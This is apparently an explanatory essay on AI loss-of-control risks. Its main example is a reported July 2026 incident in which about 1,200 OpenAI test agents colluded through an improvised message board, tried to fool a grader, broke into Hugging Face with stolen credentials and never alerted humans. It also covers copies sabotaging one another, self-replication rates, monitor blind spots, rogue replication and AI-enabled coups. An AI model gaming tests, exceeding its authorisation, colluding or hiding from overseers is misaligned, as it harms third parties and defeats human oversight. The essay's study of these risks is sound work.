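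Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were honest. They could ask the systems where their policies were leading and change course. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

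Owning something doesn't guarantee control of it, though. A person with a pension may own a tiny part of thousands of companies and direct none of them. The pension also depends on a government that enforces property rights, and someone who loses their pension can't go back to work if no employer needs people. Similarly, an AI system that faithfully serves a government department may do little for the minister who nominally runs the department, let alone for the public.

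The British monarchy is only a partial comparison for gradual disempowerment. The government still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how it spends them. However, Charles I lost his power in a civil war and was executed, and later kings gave up some of theirs because they knew what could happen. The monarchy's decline therefore doesn't show that power usually slips away unnoticed.

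Davidson's objection seems strong against the claim that everyone would lose power, but much weaker as reassurance for most people. If Kaczynski's tiny elite still controlled the machines, a former dockworker would have no more influence than if nobody did. The distinction still affects what people should do, because wider ownership and higher taxes might help a great deal if a few owners are gaining power, but won't be enough if the owners are losing power too.

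Davidson also doubts that handing decisions to AI is always a mistake, because human leaders can be selfish and incompetent. A well-aligned AI system might well govern better. People would still need a way to tell if it stopped governing well, and to replace it, which is difficult if it also supplies their information.

Davidson tried to construct the best version of the theory. In his scenario, about 20 AI companies compete in several parts of the world, and customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. More honest systems exist but sell badly. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, and the minority who object fall behind because they use AI less. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but it relies on AI systems that are somewhat misaligned without seeking power. He suspects that millions of capable AI researchers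 would either fix that flaw or turn out to be hiding something worse.

### How hard does competition push?

Companies that look after people can survive competition. Suppose two companies each earn 20 percent a year on their assets. One reinvests everything, while the other pays a tenth of its profit to its owners and so grows by 18 percent a year. After 50 years, the company that reinvests everything is about 2.3 times as large. But the other has still grown nearly 4,000-fold, so it has plenty of money to feed its owners.

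Critch's production web scenario is vague on this point. Its companies start with human owners and eventually use up the oxygen those owners need, but Critch never describes a company deciding to disregard its owners' survival.

Supervising AI may put a company at a much greater disadvantage than paying dividends does. If a port's directors take a day to approve each schedule change, and a rival's AI system makes a thousand changes a day, the directors will soon stop requiring approval. A company could therefore go on paying its owners long after they had stopped making its decisions. The owners might be rich, but they would depend on a business they no longer understood.

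A government can reduce this pressure by requiring every port to keep the same human checks, so that none gains by dropping them. Ports in countries without this rule would still have an advantage. Davidson thinks international agreement wouldn't be too difficult, because only a few states and companies lead in AI and honest AI systems could help them negotiate. Critch's scenario, in which countries loosen their rules to keep up, seems at least as realistic, especially if a government sees the benefits of automation before the next election and the costs only decades later.

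### Resistance and the problem of evidence

The dockworkers would probably act before the cranes arrive, because they have the most bargaining power while they can still close the port. In October 2024, American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in a dispute over pay and automation. Their next contract kept limits on automated equipment.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, mainly objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that slows it down. The society they describe slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", although people have often fought over new technology and changed how others used it.

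Expectations can cause such conflict before the technology arrives. If customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička thinks that a widespread belief in approaching superintelligence could disrupt society in a similar way, and calls this a "social singularity". Resistance might therefore prevent gradual disempowerment, but it could also lead to violence or bring to power a government that uses AI to suppress its opponents.

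People also have to notice the problem before they can resist it. Davidson expects them to understand gradual disempowerment much better once it begins, and thinks they can deal with many of its problems then. With a sudden takeover, they might not get that chance. This is a good reason to work on sudden takeovers first, but a weaker reason to put off work on gradual disempowerment, because by the time people understand it best, they may have already lost the leverage they would need to fix it, which came from being able to strike and from paying taxes.

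The early evidence will also be ambiguous. If wages become a smaller share of a growing economy, people may be losing influence, or they may be getting richer from investments. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the economy AI systems control and how much popular culture they produce. These figures would be useful, but delegation is hard to count. If a manager approves an AI system's recommendation after ten seconds, the company's records still show a decision signed by a human.

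High figures wouldn't prove that people had lost influence, either. A better test would be whether governments that need little from their citizens still carry out policies that voters want and powerful companies oppose. Norway offers some hope, because it grew rich from oil and stayed a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needed its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. There has not yet been a country that needed its people for none of these.

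### Power without an address

The port's scheduling system runs in a particular data centre, and an engineer could count its copies, but neither it nor any other AI system rules the city. Power lies in the connections among companies, laws and habits, which have no single location and can't be meaningfully counted. The dockworkers would be in much the same position whether every company used the same model or each had its own. The number of copies, which is so important to Karnofsky's argument, is therefore a poor measure of how much influence people have left.

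In gradual disempowerment, people hand over power to AI systems themselves, as they do to Asimov's Machines, but no single decision matters as much as activating Colossus. The off switches may all work, but people would be afraid to use them, as in Minsky's scenario. The people who most want a shutdown may also have nothing left to bargain with.

Companies' fear of falling behind and targets that are easy to measure can drive the whole process, even if no AI system seeks power. The port city's council can therefore debate a limit on automation in public, whereas Forbin and his colleagues in *Colossus* had to plot in secret. For years, an ordinary law might be enough to change course.

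## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents worked together for days on something nobody had asked them to do, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This is the best-documented case of many copies acting together against their instructions. Two reports on it came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside one. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups.

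### An impossible test and an imaginary check

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 95 percent of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

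Many of the tasks, 30 to 40 percent according to the test's designers, were impossible because the flaw in the program couldn't lead to the flag. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were finished only when they solved their task, so a stuck agent with a large budget could keep trying for days.

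Late on 8 July, a stuck agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 noticed that other agents were using the same service to install software. It found a way to leave a message there asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had a method for working out the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the research paper describing the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, but OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include it, and OpenAI notes that the effort did not raise their scores.

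This work led to the attack, because the agents hoped to find details of the grader on Hugging Face's servers. They broke in using stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws. After the first agent got in on 11 July, hundreds left their other work, and more than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the board joined the attack.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but nobody has explained it. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, but OpenAI still hadn't noticed. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, other agents then found keys that the swarm had left behind and used them to get into OpenAI's own systems, which set off an alarm on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

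OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. Its agents had been leaving one another notes since May. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that on 27 June its on-call staff traced suspicious activity to agents using the software service as an improvised message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. When the service crashed on 4 July, engineers rebuilt it and erased the board, although the managers handling the problem didn't understand what the board was. Agents built a new one about a day after the tests restarted.

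### What the investigators could examine

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their inquiry formally covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all of their evidence dates from 7 July or later. They did not investigate the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, though the investigators say they marked any important removals.

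The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Nobody could read all that in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in free credits. This was awkward because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught their reading agents making mistakes and couldn't rule out that these agents had also lied. The agents under investigation had also falsified actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts, mostly as small and obvious experiments.

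The number of agents and messages is therefore much better established than the agents' motives. OpenAI names looking up solutions as a main cause of the attack, whereas Wijk and colleagues think most agents wanted to learn about the grader. These motives overlapped. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, the analysis labeled 97 as wanting information about the grader and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

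### Assignments, quarrels and sacrifices

About ten hours after the first request for help, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget joined the board. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes so that the work could continue after PHASEONE10841's own run ended. The new agent became the main coordinator. In its reasoning, it complained of "too many duplicate efforts". It split the work of fooling the grader into several projects and sent hundreds of assignments to specific agents.

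While it was active, this coordinator sent about 10 percent of the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted one often passed parts of it on to others. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had at some point received work that came directly or indirectly from the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent.

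The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. "HOLD" meant others should wait, "VETO" blocked a plan, and some files had an owner that nobody else was supposed to overrule. In one case, an important file disappeared and its owner didn't answer. A teammate looked up what the team had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as consent.

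The agents quarrelled often enough to slow the work. Some ignored a HOLD and changed files that others were about to use. One group on Hugging Face's servers complained that another agent's programs were blocking its queue and that the agent had ignored requests to pause. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then began signing messages with cryptographic keys, although at least one of them trusted a signature without checking it.

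Much of what the group learned came from experiments that could ruin an agent's own run. On 9 July, one agent volunteered to try to make its environment restart and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, the others decided that the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the attempt. The coordinator later had other agents look for volunteers with little budget left. One recruit promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. The recruit gave in after another agent told it that it had no score to lose and that the result "saves hundreds".

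The agents often had little to lose by making these sacrifices. Many volunteers had already seen the flag and thought the grader would fail them whatever they did. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment set one up for itself, but removed it minutes before submitting because the experiment might spoil its result. Even so, agents freely shared discoveries that did not help their own scores, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents using the board without contributing to it.

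OpenAI thinks this cooperation came from training. It had taught its models to hand work to other agents and accept work from them, and the habit seems to have spread to tests where agents were supposed to work alone. The agents also took orders too readily. One agent hesitated because running a program on Hugging Face's servers would be unauthorised. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission.

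A few agents refused to join, one because the attack was "clearly unethical". Others had odd limits. An agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another, apparently the one that had found the stolen login details, vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none of them did.

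### Central direction without a central machine

Central direction had partly returned, but without a central computer. The main coordinator ran on the same kind of model as most of its followers and had no official authority over them. It led because it had a large budget, kept good notes and regularly gave out work. Any of hundreds of other agents could have done the same, and several, including JAN183411 and LILY, took on coordinating the attack on Hugging Face. The main coordinator sent only some of the assignments for the attack and lost interest when it produced nothing useful to the coordinator.

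It is hard to say whether the group could have managed without its coordinators. The attack faded after they stopped on 12 July, but many ordinary agents stopped at the same time. A fair test would remove only the coordinators. They probably reached much of the group but had only limited influence over it, since other agents made about 90 percent of assignments even when the busiest coordinator was at work.

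The board was the closest thing the agents had to a centre. It was in one place, and OpenAI could erase it along with the group's notes, but new agents soon built another, and some used smaller boards as well. In May and June, according to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI agents had also made roughly 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki and turned it into a place to share answers.

At Cursor, Lin had to design a hierarchy after a group of equals failed, whereas the ExploitGym agents built a rough one themselves. A hierarchy isn't always enough, though. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), teams of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and the games were bad under every arrangement.

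Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that working together may not make agents much more efficient either. A team of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects, while agents working separately found 21. But the team used about four times as much computation and searched more of the code. In the code that both searched, they found flaws at a similar rate per unit of computation. For the ExploitGym agents, the board may have been more valuable as a memory. An agent's notes could remain available after its run ended, and one agent could risk an experiment whose results only the others would be able to use.

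### How close it came to a takeover

Cotra, whose figures Karnofsky had used in 2022, was alarmed by the incident. She compared it with the cheating that companies had reported six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit the tests it was supposed to pass. Writing for herself rather than for METR, she said the incident felt more than halfway from that kind of cheating to a full AI takeover.

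In Cotra's account, the remaining steps run through the AI company itself. Agents set up a hidden rogue deployment on the company's computers and weaken the systems meant to detect it. The company keeps training better models, which the group recruits, and gives them more of its work. By the time the group controls the company's research, governments and armed forces may also depend on its models, and the agents can take power by force. Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, which is a much weaker claim than predicting a takeover in that time.

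"More than halfway" is only an impression, and the remaining steps look harder than the ones already taken. The group would have to stay hidden for months from people who were looking for it, and keep pursuing a shared aim as new models replaced old ones. But OpenAI took 11 days to notice the agents in July, even though they rarely tried to hide from people. Cotra's path also doesn't require an escape, and neither does Agent-5's in *AI 2027*.

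In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport rejects this way of talking. He stresses that an agent is only a simple program running a language model in a loop, and he blames OpenAI for connecting such loops to powerful tools and leaving them unsupervised. He also warns against treating the models' written reasoning as a record of their motives, because models sometimes produce plausible but invented explanations and were trained on a great deal of science fiction about rebellious machines.

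At first Newport also explained the swarm as a few loops that had each started many smaller ones, a common way to keep prompts short. Readers objected that the agents had been working on separate tasks. On 1 September he added a correction, accepting that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent loops. His original explanation had made it sound as if OpenAI had set up the swarm on purpose. Newport called the messages between unrelated loops the most unexpected part of the incident.

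His point about supervision holds up better. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not during these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, though it had improved that system with the incident in mind. In a later experiment, the model's tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The UK AI Security Institute was careless too. 80,000 Hours reports that the Institute found 19 unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of 122 of its own test runs.

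It is also reasonable to doubt the agents' written reasoning, but their actions largely support the same conclusion. Agents that already had the right flag kept working for days, which would be strange if the check they expected had no effect on their behavior. Calling the agents loops doesn't make them less dangerous, since the Xerox worm was a far simpler program and still crashed 100 computers.

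### Correlated failure and larger aims

Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation draws a different conclusion in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Anderson worries that agents which usually behave well may all go wrong in the same situation, either because they influence one another or because something in their shared surroundings affects them all. Many warnings about AI instead concern a model that secretly keeps the same bad goal wherever it runs.

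Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of cheating in an unusual situation. If they fail independently, about 10 will cheat each time the situation arises, and the other 9,990 might report them. If they fail together, usually none will cheat, but about one time in 1,000 all of them will. The average number of cheaters is the same in both cases, so testing one agent at a time can't distinguish between the two. Anderson therefore recommends using a different model as the monitor, preferably from another family.

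Anthropic found that copies tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents sharing a limited computer system all sent constant requests to get their own jobs accepted. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anderson also expects swarms to become more ambitious than the agents that form them. An agent with a difficult goal has more reason to seek help, so swarms will tend to form around difficult goals. The goals that need the most influence may then spread furthest, and the swarms that survive removal attempts will be the most persistent. The core of this argument loosely follows Oak Hu and Alex Mallen, who think AI swarms are starting to pose an indirect takeover risk. The risk is indirect because the agents need not start out seeking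 power.

The July incident supports the first step well, since the board mainly attracted agents that were stuck, but it supports the rest only weakly. The agents went from each looking for one answer to looking for a way to cheat on every task, and some began collecting passwords and access because these might be useful to the group. But Anderson himself points out that the swarm's aim remained modest, and the agents were still doing all of this to pass a test.

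He adds that researchers had anticipated the general problem. In 2025, Lewis Hammond and colleagues warned that groups of agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single member had. The field calls secret cooperation like these agents' collusion, and distinguishes it from conflict and failure to coordinate. Reducing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, agents that distrust one another's messages are harder to recruit, but they may also be worse at working together when people want them to.

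### Copies with conflicting orders

Anthropic also tested conflict directly by giving three copies of one model access to the same program. It told each copy to translate the program into a different programming language and didn't mention the others. Every model tested soon assumed that the other copies were obstructing it on purpose. The copies shut down one another's work, locked one another out and disguised their own programs as harmless ones.

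The endings varied across the models, each of which had 120 runs. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one copy had locked out the others and then let them back in. In several runs, the Mythos 5 copies agreed to a contest to see which language ran fastest. One copy looked for measurements that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers gave up the work their users had asked for.

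These copies fought because only one of them could complete its instructions, whereas the ExploitGym agents had different tasks but would all benefit from the same way of cheating. Giving copies opposing orders is an unreliable way to stop them from conspiring, as the truces show. In a pricing game, agents each told to maximise their own profit agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They matched one another's prices even when they could not exchange messages, whereas Colossus and Guardian, which also had opposing orders, needed a direct line to cooperate.

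### The five questions

The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and had footholds on servers used by Hugging Face and by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. They didn't own any computing power, and each lasted only until its budget ran out or something stopped it.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, but the 1,200 that found the board matter most, and fewer than that were active at any one time. Most were copies of one model, which made it easier for them to understand one another and to go wrong together.

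The agents gained power by breaking into systems and sharing what they found. People had given them only a test and the means to install software, but once the agents found one another, they constantly delegated work to each other. One agent's discovery could become available to hundreds within hours.

People could take back the agents' power throughout the incident. Hugging Face cut off their access, and OpenAI could have ended the runs on any day in July. OpenAI staff had considered stopping the test in June but saw no need. As Wiener had feared, the operators learned too late that they should shut the system down.

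The agents were mainly trying to pass the grader. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack, and training had taught the models to keep trying even when a task was impossible. Samuel might have called the attack on Hugging Face a subsidiary intention, since it followed from a goal that people had chosen. But no programmer had specified the rules that led to the attack, and the agents were also acting on requests from one another.

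## Data centres and the off switch in 2026

Data centres like those that ran OpenAI's agents in July 2026 are easy to find. Nearly half of the world's AI computing power is in fewer than a hundred sites, many of them visible in satellite photographs. In that respect computing is centralised again, though for a different reason than in the 1960s.

### Training in one place, running in many

To train a large model, a developer divides the training data among thousands of chips. Each group of chips uses its share to calculate how the weights should change. The groups then combine their results before the next step, so they all continue with the same weights.

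Chips training a model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each have to exchange 2 terabytes of changes at every step. Over a line that carries 100 gigabits a second, each exchange would take 160 seconds, and the chips would spend about six months waiting over 100,000 steps. Inside a data centre, thousands of short cables share the load, so the exchange takes seconds at most.

Copies of a finished model don't need to exchange anything. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, so three chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold it. A developer can run one copy in Tennessee and another in Finland, and users of either copy send and receive mostly text.

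Developers can also spread some of the training across sites, for example by laying fast private lines between them or combining results less often. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry. Spreading out training this way may become necessary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated in 2025 that the largest training run in 2027 could use computing power equal to 2.5 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, and no single site has that much yet.

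### Colossus 2 and the mainframe

The largest site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that it has computing power equivalent to that of 1.475 million H100 chips and a power capacity of 1,246 megawatts. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, has 824. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

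Colossus 2, the largest of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, has only about 8 percent of their combined power capacity. In September, when it tracked 86 sites, Epoch AI estimated that they held 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Colossus 2 therefore has perhaps 4 percent of the world total. Ownership is much more concentrated. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power.

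Under Grosch's law, buyers got more computing power for their money from a bigger machine. An AI chip costs about the same wherever it is installed, and companies put many chips in one place mainly so that they can exchange data quickly and share power and cooling.

Like a mainframe, Colossus 2 has one location and one owner, who controls access to it. It also has outside customers, as the time-sharing centres did. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic and Cursor as users alongside SpaceX's own AI business. A program on a mainframe often had nowhere else to run, but Anthropic could keep serving its models from New Carlisle if Colossus 2 lost power. The off switch has also become harder to use well, because SpaceX can cut the electricity but presumably can't tell which of Anthropic's agents are misbehaving.

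### Copies on their developer's hardware

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, discussed the July incident in a September 2026 essay for the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball pointed out that somebody could have walked up to OpenAI's computers and unplugged them as a last resort, because the agents' weights had stayed on those computers.

A developer would normally stop its agents with software, but knowing when to do so is harder. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes OpenAI's new procedure. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Pausing by default is the right rule, since in June OpenAI's staff had looked into suspicious activity and let the test continue. But half an hour is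 a long time for a fast system, equivalent to about a day of thinking at the speed *AI 2027* gives Agent-4.

Monitors also miss attacks. Anthropic tested one on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios, it missed half of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed for the test, so the monitor may do better against ordinary misbehaviour. But a model trying to avoid shutdown would also choose its attacks carefully.

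THE Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above finishing a task. The company's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement addresses the kind of behaviour the ExploitGym agents showed. The draft had not yet influenced any training.

Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, want to require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down advanced models in an emergency. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on Lieu's website, explains their AI Kill Switch Act. The act can't give developers that ability over copies on other people's computers.

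### Copies that people depend on

Minsky thought people would be afraid to unplug a computer that ran their economy. Withdrawing a popular AI model presents the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because every hospital, bank and software company that uses it would lose it at the same time. Cutting the power to a data centre is even less selective, since a blackout meant to stop one of Anthropic's agents in Memphis would also stop Cursor's agents there.

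The decision to shut off AI agents is easier when the switch can stop only the ones under suspicion. The software company MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's whole account. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 agents and loses $10 million a day if it stops them all. Stopping one suspect agent would lose it roughly $10,000 a day, so the bank can justify acting on a much weaker suspicion.

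This works if only one agent is faulty. If the fault comes from the model's weights, all 1,000 agents have it, and the bank faces the expensive choice again unless it has another developer's model ready. MuleSoft's product also relies on blocking the credentials an agent needs, which may not stop agents that steal other people's credentials, as some did in July.

### Copies on other people's hardware

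In 2024, METR described a threat model called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire money and computers, copy themselves and evade shutdown. Developers had already included self-replication in their safety policies, but they have since given it less weight. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) traces the changes. Anthropic first treated the ability as a reason for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

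Meanwhile, models got much better at copying models onto other computers. Air and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research tested whether a model could break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there without human help. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 81 percent. Both copied Qwen, an open-weight model, because they have no access to their own weights. A small version of Qwen that runs on one chip copied itself in 33 percent of attempts.

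In another run, the small Qwen model spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy launched the next. Investigators would have needed cooperation from four countries to remove every copy, which The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* calls a "jurisdictional nightmare."

However, each target computer had a single simple flaw and no further defences, and Futurism quotes a critic who compared such test environments to "soft jelly". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* weighed two older studies of replication and found that their results conflicted. Neither showed a model replicating for long while also finding computing power and avoiding detection, which would be much harder than setting up a copy in an hour.

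### Agents that pay their own way

A copy would need an income to last. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, describes how an agent might come to support itself. At first someone else pays for its computing and can stop it by ending the program. It becomes self-funding once its expected revenue covers its costs, but the company that hosts it can still switch it off. That no longer stops the agent once it can start copies elsewhere faster than people remove them. A fully self-sovereign agent can also change its own methods and code when platforms block it.

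Agents that run on cheap models may soon be able to fund themselves. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a different system that costs about a dollar an hour to run. An agent with those earnings and that running cost would make a profit of about $32 a week if it ran continuously.

The number of copies can rise or fall very quickly, depending on whether copying is faster than removal. Suppose there are 100 copies, and each starts a new one every 10 days on average. If people take 20 days on average to find and remove a copy, there will be about 9,000 after three months. If they take 5 days, about five will be left after one month.

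Small agents of roughly this kind already exist. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, where agents have held their own cryptocurrency wallets and created successors since 2024. The agents run on protected hardware that prevents even the person who launched them from extracting their keys. Their main income comes from issuing joke cryptocurrencies, an unreliable source, and some lineages have died out.

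Ball took the term "self-sovereign" from Song and distinguishes it from "rogue". The July agents were rogue because they acted without permission, but they weren't self-sovereign. A self-sovereign agent might obey the law and do freelance work. Ball considers such agents inevitable, partly because some well-resourced people have told him they plan to release them.

He opposes a complete ban, which he thinks would push honest agents into crime. He would rather give every agent a permanent identifier linked either to a responsible person or to a record that the agent has no such person. Authorities could then freeze a criminal agent's assets and exclude it from legal business. The scheme would hinder a rogue agent only if cloud companies almost everywhere checked the identifiers. An agent able to steal passwords might also steal an identity.

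A few self-funding agents may be "inevitable", but Qu and colleagues make the more careful claim that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". The number matters because the police could deal with a few dozen such agents, whereas a few million could take over.

### How many could hide

Ball sees the cost of computing as the one built-in limit on replication. If a copy of a large model needs a server with eight AI chips, and each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the server costs about $175,000 a year. A thousand servers would cost $175 million a year, which would be hard to earn without attracting attention. They would need only 8,000 chips, or about half a percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, so money would probably be a tighter limit than hardware. A model that fits on one chip would cost about $22,000 a year. Many more copies of a model that size could run undetected, but they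 would be less capable.

Earning money is getting easier for AI agents. Qu and colleagues pointed out in April that the best agents had completed only 2.5 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance work. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. But an agent can't simply copy Fable, because Anthropic keeps the model's weights secret. It could pay for access over the internet, and some services accept cryptocurrency, but the company that runs the model could end that access.

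A copy could also steal computing time. The Morris worm could use thousands of ordinary computers, but a large model needs machines with AI chips, and their owners are likely to notice if expensive chips are busy with someone else's work. A few companies own most of the world's AI computing, which makes rogue copies easier to find. If the five largest owners checked their machines and customers thoroughly, rogue copies would be left with the other 29 percent. That is still a large share, and it includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, as well as government-backed projects.

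A proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, would go further by requiring AI chips to have a valid licence to keep working. Whoever issued the licences could then cut off a rogue copy wherever it ran. Axios notes that versions of the technology exist but would have to withstand sophisticated attacks, and that countries would need to coordinate to put it in all advanced chips. The technology also wouldn't affect chips already sold without it.

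### Stopping an AI that has spread worldwide

If rogue copies did spread widely, governments would have no good way to remove them all. In the *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variation on the *AI 2027* scenario, removing every copy would mean shutting down most data centres. Governments decide this would be too disruptive and go after the most harmful copies first.

In a study for the RAND Corporation, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do alone and quickly against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. A strong pulse covers about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building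 with metal siding would cut the pulse inside to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulses would probably do more harm to power grids, which people also need. Other nuclear powers might mistake the operation for a first strike.

Shutting down the internet is another possibility. Its address book depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. Disabling these servers might not stop an AI, because other computers keep copies of the addresses for a day or so and the AI could store the ones it needed. Cutting cables would be slower, since there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 exchange points. Paul Baran had worked at RAND on networks that could survive an attack, and the internet's ability to survive damage also makes it hard to shut down deliberately. Disconnection would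 also leave every copy of the AI running where it was, and the people hunting for the copies would lose their own means of communication.

The remaining option is to release other programs against the AI. Some would multiply and use up its computing power, and others would find and delete it, as Reaper did with Creeper in the 1970s. Vermeer considers this more targeted but speculative, and warns that people might lose control of the new programs too.

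He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that preventing the situation is far more important. That seems right for the extreme case he chose, but it may not apply to milder ones, because he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres. He thinks these would be better whenever people know where the AI is running, but they might not know at first. In a RAND exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents, participants playing senior American officials needed to establish who was behind the attack before they could settle on an international response.

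### Who holds the switch

Concentrated computing makes AI easier to switch off, but it also gives a few people control of a very large AI workforce. Wiener feared that a small group would use a governing machine against everyone else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how that might happen with AI more capable than the best human experts.

AI systems that obey one person could replace the soldiers, officials and workers who might otherwise refuse an order. A president might openly insist on such loyalty from military robots. The head of an AI company might arrange it secretly, by telling the company's AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors until one of them controlled weapons. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup or hack the army's robots. They wouldn't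 need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

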